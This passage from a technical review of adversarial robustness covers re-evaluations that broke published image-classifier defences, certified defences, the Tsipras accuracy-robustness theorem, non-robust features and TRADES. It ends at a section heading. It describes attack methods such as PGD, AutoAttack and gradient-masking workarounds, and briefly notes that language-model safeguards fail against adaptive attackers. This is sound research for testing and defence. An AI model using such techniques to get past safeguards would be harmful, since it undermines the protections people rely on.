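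Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that an attack has failed for the wrong reason. A one-step attack should not beat an iterative one, an attacker who cannot see the network should not beat one who can, and random guessing should not find adversarial examples that PGD misses. With an unlimited budget, every attack should succeed. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a defence that broke this last rule. The defence, based on error-correcting codes, had a reported accuracy of nearly 40% at an L-infinity budget of 0.5, half the full range of pixel values. That budget is enough to turn every picture the same grey, and a classifier can give the grey picture only one label, so true robust accuracy cannot exceed 10% on a test set with ten equally common classes. The defence's creators had taken the same results as evidence against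 gradient masking, because accuracy fell quickly as the budget grew.

### Four re-evaluations, 2017 to 2020

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten methods for detecting and rejecting adversarial examples, taken from the first seven papers to propose such detectors. They measured detection rates and the average L2 size of the change an attacker needed, rather than robust accuracy. Six methods did much worse than their creators believed, even against a stronger attack that ignored the detector. Carlini and Wagner then designed an attack for each method. Five methods gave no extra robustness, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

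One detector, a small network that takes the classifier's internal signals as input, caught 99% of the adversarial examples from simple attacks on CIFAR-10. Against a stronger attack not designed to evade it, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and rejected 28% of ordinary pictures. When they designed the attack to fool the detector as well, it succeeded, and the average change to the image rose only from 0.169 to 0.227, still too small to see. Another method worked on MNIST only because the border pixels of the digits are almost always zero and typical attacks alter them. This difference disappears on CIFAR-10.

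Of the ten detection methods Carlini and Wagner attacked, the most successful ran the classifier many times with random parts switched off and rejected an image if the answers varied too much. It still caught 60% of the adversarial examples from their first tailored attack, but after they changed the loss function, the attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the attack needed changes about five times as large as for an undefended network, though people still could not see them. Carlini and Wagner considered this method the only one of the ten they had not completely broken.

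Athalye and colleagues examined all nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the network but offered no proof. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. The other two used adversarial training, and their claims held. Mądry and colleagues' network kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks with a perturbation budget of 0.031. The other method, a variant that needs less computation, had claimed only 16% at about half that budget.

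By 2020, testing had improved. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that almost no published defences came with adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did in 2020. They selected thirteen defences from the leading conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, each illustrating a different idea. They got past all thirteen, one of which protected speech recognition rather than images. Twelve of the thirteen teams that created the defences confirmed the results.

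The table compares claimed and re-measured robust accuracy for some of the image classifiers in the two later studies. For ME-Net, the claimed figures come from Tramèr and colleagues' reproduction of the original test. All budgets are in the L-infinity norm, and 8/255 is about 0.031.

| Defence | Dataset | Budget | Claimed (%) | Re-measured (%) | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 50 | 0 | Athalye and colleagues |
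| Thermometer encoding, adversarially trained | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 80 | 30 | Athalye and colleagues |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 46 | 9 | Athalye and colleagues |
| k-Winners-Take-All | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 13.1 | 0 | Tramèr and colleagues |
| k-Winners-Take-All, adversarially trained | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 50.0 | 0.16 | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Error-correcting codes | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 57 | under 5 | Tramèr and colleagues |
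| Ensemble diversity | CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 48.4 | 0 | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Mixup inference, adversarially trained | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | about 57 | 43.9 | Tramèr and colleagues |
| ME-Net | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 35 | 15 | Tramèr and colleagues |
| ME-Net, adversarially trained | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 50 | 32 | Tramèr and colleagues |

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel intensity with a row of zeros and ones. PixelDefend uses a generative model to replace the image with a similar, more probable one before classifying it. k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the largest signals in each layer, a design meant to make the loss jump about chaotically and so deprive attackers of a gradient. ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest.

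Several of these additions made adversarial training worse. Adversarially trained networks had 30% accuracy under attack with thermometer encoding, compared with 47% without it, and 32% with ME-Net, compared with more than 40% without it. The added component probably hampered the attack that produced the training pictures, so the network trained on pictures that were far from the worst case and had no resistance to a better attack.

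Most of the original tests had failed for mundane reasons. The ensemble-diversity defence had been tested with only ten steps of PGD. When Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, accuracy fell from 48% to 26%. It fell to 20% with 50 steps, 10% with 250 steps, and 7% with three attempts per picture. A different kind of attack, which starts from a wrongly labelled picture and moves towards the original, reduced it to zero. The error-correcting-code defence applied an exponential and then a logarithm, which cancel out on paper but make the computed gradients unstable. Removing these redundant steps broke most of the defence.

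Even a careful evaluation could overstate robustness. One defence used an adversarially trained detector for each class, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to survive. Its original evaluation included a sensible adaptive attack, but the loss rewarded raising the scores of the detectors for all the wrong classes, when an attacker needs to fool only one. With the detectors wrongly rejecting 5% of ordinary pictures, attacking one class at a time lowered robust accuracy from 55% to 37% for one version of the classifier and from 30% to 11% for the other.

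*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a test that needs no tailoring to each defence. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers at recent leading conferences. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure in all but two cases, and more than 10% lower for 13 models.

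Croce and Hein traced many overestimates of robustness to PGD's fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss, which is unreliable when a network is very confident. Suppose the correct class has a score of 0 and every other class has −200, which is roughly what Tramèr and colleagues saw in one defence. The probability of each wrong class is then about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷. Single-precision arithmetic rounds this to zero, so the gradient of the loss is also zero. Dividing all the scores by a positive constant would leave every answer unchanged and could restore the gradient. Across 43 models, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the best fixed-step PGD with cross-entropy loss, and fell to 48.53% under an attack with an adaptive step size and a loss unaffected by such rescaling.

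Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack. Tramèr and colleagues tested four of the same defences, and their own attacks completely broke two that AutoAttack only partly defeated. AutoAttack also cannot run directly on defences that detect and reject images.

### Ensemble everything everywhere

The limits of AutoAttack mattered again in 2024, when Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed the defence "Ensemble everything everywhere". They claimed more than 90% standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, and robust accuracies of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 at a budget of 8/255. The defence classified each image in one pass through the network.

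The defence copies the picture at several resolutions, adds random noise to the copies and feeds them all to the network together. It then takes a prediction from each of several layers and combines these with a rule called CrossMax. The rule subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest resulting score across the layers from all of that class's scores, and finally takes the k-th highest value for each class. The released code uses k = 3.

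An example with k = 2 shows why CrossMax looks robust. Suppose three layers give (cat, dog) scores of (5, 1), (4, 2) and (0, 30), the last because an attacker has taken control of that layer. A simple average gives 3 for cat and 11 for dog, so the attack succeeds. CrossMax turns the scores into (0, −4), (0, −2) and (−30, 0). The second-highest values are 0 for cat and −2 for dog, so the classifier answers "cat". But the gradient depends only on the middle layer, because the dog value is that layer's dog score minus its cat score, and the cat value stays at 0 under small changes. An attacker following the gradient therefore learns nothing about the other two layers.

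Another, more persuasive sign of robustness was that an attack with no budget limit, starting from a blank image and aiming for "cat", produced cat-like features. Researchers had seen this before in networks that really were robust, and it suggested that the gradients were sound.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its official code and attacked it. To check the original test, they replaced the network's last layer with one trained so that every picture had an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original attack. The attack found one for only 60% of the pictures, so it was too weak to support the claim of robustness. They then improved the attack in stages. The table gives the accuracy on 100 test pictures after each stage.

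| Attack | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| The same, computed on a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| The same, with gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| The same, with more averaging and a different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Better of two attacks on each picture | 10.9 | 13.6 |

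The attacker computes the adversarial images on the averaging copy, then tests them on the real defence, including CrossMax. Most of the apparent robustness therefore came from the difficulty of finding adversarial images. With a sample of 100 images, the standard error on a figure near 11% is about three percentage points, far too small to explain the gap from the claimed robustness. The re-evaluation did not test the models behind the 72% figure, which were larger, trained for longer and, in some cases, adversarially trained, because their creators had not released them. It instead tested a version that had scored 62% under AutoAttack.

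The first re-evaluation contained an error. Its attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured the budget from the previous stage's output, so the total change could be many times 8/255. Fort found the mistake, and the figures above come from the corrected version. The corrected attack saves its images, and a separate program checks them against the original images and the unmodified defence.

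Similar ideas had failed before. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reported that combining several weak defences gave little more protection than each one alone. ME-Net's gradients had looked meaningful, but the defence was not very robust.

### Certified defences

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change within a stated budget alters the label of a given picture, so no later attack within that budget can succeed on that picture. Some methods calculate a guaranteed lower limit on a network's robustness and train the network to raise it. Randomized smoothing, the other main approach, treats the network as a black box. It adds random noise to many copies of the picture, often a thousand or more, has the network label each one, and returns the most common label.

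The proof relies on the overlap between two clouds of noisy pictures. Suppose the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped) with standard deviation σ in every pixel value, and the network gives the top label to a share p of all noisy copies. An attacker who shifts the picture by an L2 distance r shifts the whole cloud by r. The new cloud overlaps heavily with the old one if r is small compared with σ, so the share of votes for the top label cannot fall below a known limit:

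$$p_{\text{new}}\ \ge\ \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The label stays the same as long as this limit is above one half, which is true for every r below σ·Φ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.25 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and p = 0.99, the guaranteed radius is 0.25 × 2.33 ≈ 0.58, which exceeds the L2 budget of 0.5 that RobustBench uses for CIFAR-10. The defender has to estimate p from a sample, so the guarantee holds only at a chosen confidence level.

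A larger σ gives a larger radius but lowers standard accuracy, because the network has to recognise noisier pictures. Even if all 1,000 noisy copies receive the same label, the defender can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least 0.993, which limits the radius to about 2.46σ. Covering every L-infinity change of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 picture this way requires an L2 radius of 1.74, and therefore a σ of at least 0.71. Noise that strong hides most of what a picture of 32 by 32 pixels shows.

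Croce and Hein wrote in 2020 that provable defences could not yet compete with adversarial training on datasets like CIFAR-10 at large perturbation budgets. The five-layer provable network on RobustBench is an extreme example of the accuracy these defences can lose, mislabelling more than half of ordinary images. Part of the gap in robust accuracy comes from how it is measured, since a certificate gives only a lower bound.

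### Failed defences as evidence

Designers of a defence try several versions and keep those that do best against the available attacks. A version can do well because the network resists small changes to its input or because the attack fails to find the changes that would fool it, and the second seems much easier to achieve. Tramèr and colleagues state this as an informal rule that, for any given attack, one can build a defence that stops it without being robust. Even honest and careful researchers will therefore tend to overestimate their own defences. Safeguards for language models have followed the same pattern, doing well on fixed tests and much worse against attackers who adapt.

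The failures are also evidence that the problem is hard. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues write that all empirical defences except those based on adversarial training have ended up broken. The literature they summarise probably favours successful attacks, because researchers who fail to break a defence have less to publish. Athalye and colleagues' study is less open to this objection because it covered every eligible paper from one conference. There too, only the claims based on adversarial training survived.

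Methods other than adversarial training may still help. ME-Net's underlying network was trained without adversarial examples, yet Tramèr and colleagues could not push its accuracy below 10%. "Ensemble everything everywhere" kept about 11%, while an ordinary network falls to roughly zero at the same budget. Better attacks might remove the remaining accuracy, but Tramèr and colleagues explicitly decline to call the techniques worthless.

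The failures of these defences mainly remove apparent counterexamples to the trade-off. Most of the remaining evidence comes from adversarial training and certified methods, which usually lower standard accuracy. The loss could come from a conflict in the data itself, from too little data, or from nobody having found a better method. Ruling out a better method would require a proof that covers every possible classifier, and such a proof has to start from exact assumptions about the data.

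## A distribution on which accuracy and robustness must conflict: Tsipras and colleagues, 2018

Tsipras and colleagues proved that, on an artificial distribution with two classes, every classifier with very high standard accuracy has low robust accuracy. The proof can be checked by hand. It is harder to tell how far the result carries over to real images, because the distribution has little in common with photographs.

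### One strong feature and many weak ones

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has d + 1 features:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1)$$

The strong feature, x₁, agrees with the label with probability p, which is at least one half. The other d features are weak, each normally distributed with variance 1 and mean η for one class and −η for the other. Given the label, all the features are independent.

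With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a classifier that uses one weak feature is right 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 weak features cancels most of the noise. The average is centred at 0.03y with a standard deviation of 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so it has the same sign as y with probability Φ(3), or 99.87%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to ε = 0.06, which is 2η, can subtract 0.06y from each weak feature and so move its centre from 0.03y to −0.03y. The average then lies three standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, and the averaging classifier's accuracy falls from 99.87% to 0.13%. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot reverse its sign, and the classifier that uses only this feature keeps its 95% accuracy.

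The Bayes-optimal classifier uses both kinds of feature. It adds 2.94 times x₁ to 0.06 times the sum of the weak features and predicts the sign of the total. The weak features' term is typically about 18 in size, so it nearly always outweighs the x₁ term. This classifier has a standard accuracy of 99.95%, and the same attack cuts its accuracy to 0.6%.

### Theorem 2.1 and its proof

Theorem 2.1 covers every possible classifier on this distribution. If a classifier has standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ, then against an L-infinity attacker with ε ≥ 2η its robust accuracy is at most

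$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

The proof uses only the attack described above. G₊ and G₋ denote the distributions of the weak features when the label y is +1 and −1, respectively. They have the same shape, and their centres differ by 2η in every feature. Subtracting 2ηy from each weak feature therefore swaps the two distributions.

For any classifier, let p₊₋ be the probability that it answers +1 when the strong feature is +1 and the weak features come from G₋. Define p₊₊, p₋₊ and p₋₋ in the same way, with the sign of the strong feature first. Two combinations of these numbers are enough for the proof:

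$$a=(1-p_{++})+p_{--},\qquad b=(1-p_{-+})+p_{+-}$$

Without an attack, the strong feature is right with probability p, and then the strong and weak features point to the same label. The classifier's error rate on such inputs is a/2, the average over the two labels. With probability 1 − p the strong feature is wrong and the weak features contradict it, and the error rate there is b/2. So

$$\text{standard error}=\tfrac12\big(p\,a+(1-p)\,b\big)$$

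Suppose next that the label is +1, the strong feature is correctly +1, and the attacker has made the weak features look like G₋. The classifier is right if it answers +1, which happens with probability p₊₋. But the same kind of input also occurs without an attack, when the label is −1 and the strong feature happens to be wrong. There the answer +1 is an error. Each correct answer under attack corresponds in this way to a wrong answer on ordinary data. The attack merely changes how often each kind of input appears, since inputs with conflicting features now have probability p instead of 1 − p:

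$$\text{accuracy under this attack}=\tfrac12\big((1-p)\,a+p\,b\big)$$

The weight on b has grown by a factor of p/(1 − p), and the weight on a has shrunk or stayed the same, because p is at least one half. Neither a nor b can be negative, so the accuracy under attack is at most p/(1 − p) times the standard error. The standard error is at most δ, so the accuracy under attack is at most δp/(1 − p), which proves the theorem. A stronger attack could only lower the accuracy further.

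With p = 0.95 the factor is 19. A classifier with 96% standard accuracy has at most 76% robust accuracy, and one with 99% has at most 19%. For the Bayes-optimal classifier the ceiling is about 1%. Robust accuracy also cannot exceed standard accuracy, so the highest robust accuracy possible on this distribution is 95%, where the two limits meet. The classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches it.

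A classifier can also come close to the ceiling by mixing two rules. If it chooses at random for each input, using the strong feature alone 19% of the time and the Bayes-optimal rule otherwise, its standard accuracy is 99% and its robust accuracy is at least 18%.

### What the proof assumes

For the conflict to arise, the attacker must be able to make the weak features of one class look like those of the other, which requires a budget of at least 2η and classes that overlap. At a quarter of that budget, ε = 0.015, the average of the weak features is still 1.5 standard deviations on the correct side, and the averaging classifier keeps 93.3% accuracy under the same kind of attack. If every possible input of one class were more than 2ε from every possible input of the other, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier would exist.

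Distances within a finite sample cannot rule out such an overlap, although measurements on image datasets seem to count against it by finding the classes far apart in pixel space. In this artificial distribution, every possible input can occur under either label, yet two random inputs from opposite classes typically differ by more than 5 in at least one feature, over 80 times the budget.

The strong feature must also be imperfect. If p were 1, a classifier could use it alone and have perfect standard and robust accuracy. Accuracy falls by about five percentage points in the example because the strong feature is wrong 5% of the time, and a different p would give a different loss. Nobody knows what value of p would correspond to photographs, so the theorem can't predict the drop of roughly eight points that adversarial training causes on CIFAR-10.

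More data would not remove the trade-off on this distribution, because the theorem holds for every classifier, including one whose designer knows the distribution exactly. This distinguishes the theorem from explanations based on a shortage of data.

In this example, the best robust classifier has 95% standard accuracy and 95% robust accuracy, whereas the most robust CIFAR-10 network in the benchmark record has 93.68% standard accuracy and at most 73.71% robust accuracy. The theorem describes how standard accuracy can be lost, but it does not explain the network's gap of at least 19.97 points between standard and robust accuracy.

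### Why ordinary training does not find the robust classifier

A classifier with 95% robust accuracy exists on this distribution, but ordinary training does not favor it. Theorem 2.2 makes this precise for a soft-margin support vector machine, a linear classifier trained with a penalty whenever the score for the correct class falls below 1. The theorem assumes p ≤ 0.975 and η ≥ 4/√d. The η in the example above is slightly too small, since 4/√10,000 is 0.04, so here η = 0.04 and ε = 0.08.

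By symmetry, the best linear classifier gives every weak feature the same weight, so the weak features can be replaced by a single quantity z, their sum divided by √d, which has mean 4y and variance 1. The classifier's score is w₁x₁ + vz, with the weights scaled so that w₁² + v² = 1. If v were below 1/√2, the inputs on which the strong feature is wrong would add more than 0.0004 to the average penalty. A classifier that uses z alone has an average penalty below 0.0004, so the best classifier has v of at least 1/√2. Then z outweighs the strong feature whenever it is more than 1 from zero. It is that far on the correct side for over 99% of ordinary inputs and on the wrong side for over 99% of attacked ones, so standard accuracy is above 99% and robust accuracy is below 1%.

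In adversarial training, a weak feature with weight w adds ηw on average to the score for the correct class, but the worst L-infinity attack subtracts εw, at least twice as much. The best classifier therefore gives every weak feature a weight of zero and uses only x₁. Its standard accuracy is p, as is its robust accuracy against any budget below 1.

Tsipras and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is necessary in this setting. That is true if the alternative is to minimise the ordinary loss on all the features, but someone who knew which features were weak could delete them and train as usual.

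Tsipras and colleagues tested this on MNIST by training linear classifiers to tell the digit 5 from the digit 7 at an L-infinity budget of 0.2. A pixel should help a robust linear classifier only if its correlation with the label is larger than roughly the budget. As expected, ordinary training gave weight even to weakly correlated pixels, while adversarial training gave no weight to pixels below a correlation threshold. Ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels produced a robust classifier, and with few enough pixels it was more robust than the adversarially trained one. Adding more weakly correlated pixels raised standard accuracy and lowered robust accuracy.

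The test accuracies reported for the adversarially trained classifier, 70.05% on unaltered digits and 74.65% on attacked ones, must contain an error because an attack cannot raise accuracy. Its training-set accuracies, 94.05% and 76.05%, are consistent. Ordinary training gave training-set accuracies of 98.38% and 13.69%. The experiment supports the mechanism on a simple task, but its test figures are not reliable enough to use.

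The same group trained a small residual network on CIFAR-10 at three L-infinity budgets, using either only attacked images or an equal mix of attacked and ordinary ones. All accuracies in the table are percentages.

| Budget | Standard accuracy, all attacked | Standard accuracy, half attacked | Robust accuracy, all attacked | Robust accuracy, half attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.64 | 90.13 | 69.92 | 69.10 |
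| 4/255 | 86.54 | 88.27 | 57.79 | 55.60 |
| 8/255 | 79.57 | 84.72 | 41.93 | 37.56 |

Ordinary training gave 92.20% standard accuracy and at most 1% robust accuracy. The drop in standard accuracy under adversarial training grows steadily with the perturbation budget, from 2.6 points to 12.6. Data with weak features of many strengths would produce this pattern, because each increase in the budget makes more of them unusable. A network that was too small would probably also do worse at larger budgets, so the pattern is consistent with the theorem but doesn't rule out that explanation.

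### Do real images have non-robust features?

The theorem applies to photographs only if they contain something like the weak features. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested this directly. Their group overlaps heavily with the one that proved the theorem. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if its average product with the label is positive, and robustly useful if this is still true after the attacker has done the most damage possible within the budget Δ:

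$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ \ge\ \rho>0,\qquad\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ \ge\ \gamma>0$$

In the example with p = 0.95, η = 0.03 and ε = 0.06, the strong feature scores 0.90 without an attack and 0.84 with one. The average of the weak features, suitably scaled, is useful but non-robust, because it scores 0.95 without an attack and −0.95 with one.

For the main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10. They then chose a new target class for each training picture and altered the picture with 100 steps of PGD, within an L2 limit of 0.5, to make the network assign it to that class. They saved the altered picture with the target class as its label. A picture of a cat still looks like a cat to a person but has a label such as "dog". They trained a new network on these pictures in the ordinary way and tested it on the original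 test set, with the correct labels.

In one version they chose the target class at random. In the other they always used the next class in the list, so every cat received the same wrong label. They repeated both on Restricted ImageNet, which groups about 200 ImageNet classes into nine broad ones such as dog, bird and fish. The table gives accuracy on the unaltered test pictures.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 (%) | Restricted ImageNet (%) |
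|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered pictures, random target class | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered pictures, next class as target | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Random guessing gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most informative because the visible content of its pictures is misleading. A network that learned from that content would have learned to label cats as the next class, and would get nearly every test picture wrong. The trained network got 43.7% right, so it must have learned mostly from the tiny alterations, and the patterns in them must also occur in ordinary photographs of the target class.

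Applying the same attack and relabelling to the theorem's artificial distribution makes the weak features agree with the new label, while the strong feature contradicts it 95% of the time. The best classifier for the relabelled data would have 99.4% accuracy on the original data. The result on CIFAR-10 is far lower, so real images match the artificial distribution only in part. The alterations reflect only what one network had learned, and the visible content evidently still misled the second network on many test images.

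Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. For each training picture, they took an unrelated picture and altered it until the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network responded to it almost as it did to the original. The new picture, which kept the original's label, should contain the features that the robust network uses and little else related to the label. They trained ordinary networks on these pictures and, as a control, repeated the procedure starting from a non-robust network.

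| Training method and data | Standard accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, L2 0.25 (%) | Robust accuracy, L2 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original pictures | 95.25 | 4.49 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training, original pictures | 90.83 | 82.48 | 70.90 |
| Ordinary training, pictures from the robust network | 85.40 | 48.20 | 21.85 |
| Ordinary training, pictures from the non-robust network | 87.68 | 0.82 | 0.0 |

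Ordinary training on the modified data gave some robustness, so part of the weakness comes from the data and not from the training method. Accuracy under attack levelled off as the number of PGD steps rose to 2,500, and a different loss gave a similar figure. The resulting network is still much less robust than an adversarially trained one. The method also requires an adversarially trained network, so it doesn't reduce the computation needed for a defence.

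Non-robust features would also help explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. Two networks trained on similar data would learn similar weak features, so an attack on those features would work against both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the altered pictures with next-class labels. Adversarial examples from the original network most often fooled the architectures that learned most from these pictures.

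### The published replies

*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) introduces a set of replies that the online journal Distill published in August 2019. In one of them, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that come from flaws in a particular classifier rather than from the data. They don't transfer to other networks, and a network trained on them does not learn to classify ordinary pictures. Ilyas and colleagues accept this. They claim that non-robust features are one cause of adversarial examples, and that a network will stay vulnerable as long as its training lets it use those features.

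Another objection to the random-target experiment is that the alteration might add a trace of a robust feature of the target class, which would help the second network even without non-robust features. Gabriel Goh measured this effect in a reply, *Robust Feature Leakage*, and found that it could produce a small amount of test accuracy. The next-class version answers the objection because its robust features point to the wrong label.

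Goh's other reply, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), pointed out that a feature can meet the definition in ways its inventors did not intend. For example, adding a useless but fragile signal to a robust feature makes a combination that is useful and non-robust. Ilyas and colleagues concede that the definition allows this, but argue that networks trained on such signals would not have classified the original test pictures correctly.

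Wallace's reply (2019), *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, affects the interpretation most. Wallace trained a network on a completely mislabelled dataset, without altering the pictures, and it still did well on the original test set. On this view, the relabelled-data experiment is a special case of learning from another model's errors. Some of the 43.7% might then come from information about the first network contained in its mistakes, so the figure would not be a clean measure of how much information non-robust features carry. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) credited the replies with refining the account, for instance by making useful non-robust features visible.

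Later papers disagree about how much the experiments settle. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) treats it as unavoidable that these features are more than overfitting to one training set, and suggests that people may miss them because of limits in human perception. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers a rival explanation in its title. Superposition means a network stores more features than it has neurons, so the features interfere with one another. If that were the main cause, the weakness would come more from the network than from the data.

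Non-robust features in photographs do not by themselves imply a trade-off. Ilyas and colleagues describe a distribution on which ordinary training learns an accurate but fragile classifier, while adversarial training finds one that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Their relabelling experiment is evidence that images have something like the theorem's weak features, but not that the robust features of a photograph are imperfect, which the theorem also requires.

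### Exact trade-offs for Gaussian classes

The conflict can also arise without a special strong feature, when all the features are Gaussian. Dobriban and colleagues and Javanmard and colleagues have both derived exact trade-offs for such data. The calculation below gives the exact size of the loss, using formulas from Kumano's *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026). Kumano credits the form of the best robust classifier to earlier work.

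Let the two classes have means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the features vary. The attacker may change the input by an L2 distance of up to r. The classifier with the best standard accuracy weights the features by Σ⁻¹μ, and so relies heavily on features that vary little. The classifier with the best robust accuracy uses

$$w=(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu,\qquad\text{where}\quad \tau\,\lVert(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu\rVert_2=r$$

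Here I is the identity matrix, and τ is a number that is zero without an attacker and grows with the attacker's budget. Adding τ to every variance makes the low-variance features look noisier than they are, which reduces their weight.

For example, a distribution could have two independent features, one with mean 1.5y and standard deviation 1, and the other with mean 0.3y and standard deviation 0.1. The best standard classifier gives them weights of 1.5 and 30. Its standard accuracy is 99.96%, but its accuracy against an attacker with r = 0.58 is 3.3%. The best robust classifier at that budget has τ = 0.5 and weights of 1 and 0.59. Its robust accuracy is 84.2%, but its standard accuracy is 95.3%, which is 4.7 points lower than the standard classifier's, and more data would not reduce that gap. The best robust classifier here is also much less accurate under attack than without an attack,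 as on CIFAR-10 but unlike in the distribution of Theorem 2.1.

If both features had the same standard deviation, the best standard and best robust classifiers would weight them in the same proportions, since adding τ to equal variances changes only the overall scale. Robust accuracy would still be lower than standard accuracy, but improving one would not require giving up any of the other. Overlapping classes and a powerful attacker are therefore not enough to force a trade-off.

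Kumano proves the same pattern for linear transformers, simplified versions of the networks behind current language models. The transformer receives labelled examples of a new task in its input and classifies a further input without any change to its weights. In training it sees many tasks, each a randomly rotated copy of the same pair of Gaussian classes. The theorem holds in the limit of infinitely many tasks and examples, with enough layers and a budget smaller than the length of μ. If the useful directions have at least two different variances, an adversarially trained transformer's standard error exceeds that of the best possible classifier by a fixed positive amount. If they all have the same variance, there is no loss. For the two-feature example above, the theorem gives the same loss of 4.7 points.

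Kumano also trained standard six-layer transformers on two-class tasks made from real images. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training lowered standard accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% and raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%. On Caltech-256, standard accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6% and robust accuracy rose from 23.8% to 62.4%. The drop in standard accuracy on Caltech-256 is smaller than the variation between the five runs, so only the drop on Tiny ImageNet is clear. Neither dataset is Gaussian, and a drop on real images could have other causes.

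### "May be at odds" and "is inherent"

Tsipras and colleagues claim a proof only for their own simple distribution, and they are cautious about real images. The title says that robustness "may be" at odds with accuracy, and in the abstract they write that there "may exist an inherent tension" between the two. They write that the drop in accuracy seen in practice is not necessarily an artefact of adversarial training and may be an inevitable consequence of the different goals of accuracy and robustness. They say their analysis "potentially explains" this drop.

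Some of this caution is missing from later citations. Bunzel credits the 2018 analysis with showing that the trade-off "is inherent, not merely an artifact of suboptimal training". That is correct for the artificial distribution, where no training method can avoid the trade-off. But Bunzel is writing about networks trained on photographs, and for those the theorem does not rule out poor training as a cause. Kumano cites the same work for the weaker claim that adversarially trained models may be less accurate on unaltered inputs.

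## TRADES: splitting robust error into two parts and choosing the balance

Tsipras and colleagues proved that accuracy and robustness can conflict, but their theorem doesn't give engineers a way to balance the two. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues introduced TRADES, a training method that sets the balance with one adjustable number. They derived the method by splitting robust error into two parts.

### Natural error and boundary error

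Suppose a classifier assigns each input to one of two classes, +1 or −1, according to the sign of a score f(x). Its natural error is the share of unaltered inputs it gets wrong, or one minus standard accuracy. Its robust error is one minus robust accuracy.

If the classifier gets an input wrong without an attack, that input counts toward robust error, because making no change is one of the attacker's options. If it gets the input right, the input counts only if some point within ε has a score of the opposite sign. The decision boundary, where the answer switches, then passes within ε of the input. Zhang and colleagues call the share of inputs that are correctly classified but this close to the boundary the boundary error. No input can be both right and wrong, so the two shares add up exactly:

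$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f)=\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}(f)+\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}(f)$$

The identity holds for every classifier on any data, and boundary error equals standard accuracy minus robust accuracy. According to the leaderboard figures, the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues has a natural error of 12.86% and a boundary error of 43.10%, while the 2024 record holder has 6.32% and 19.97%. Both parts fell by slightly more than half, so boundary error still makes up about three quarters of robust error. The identity does not require one part to rise when the other falls.

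### A rule that is always right and never robust

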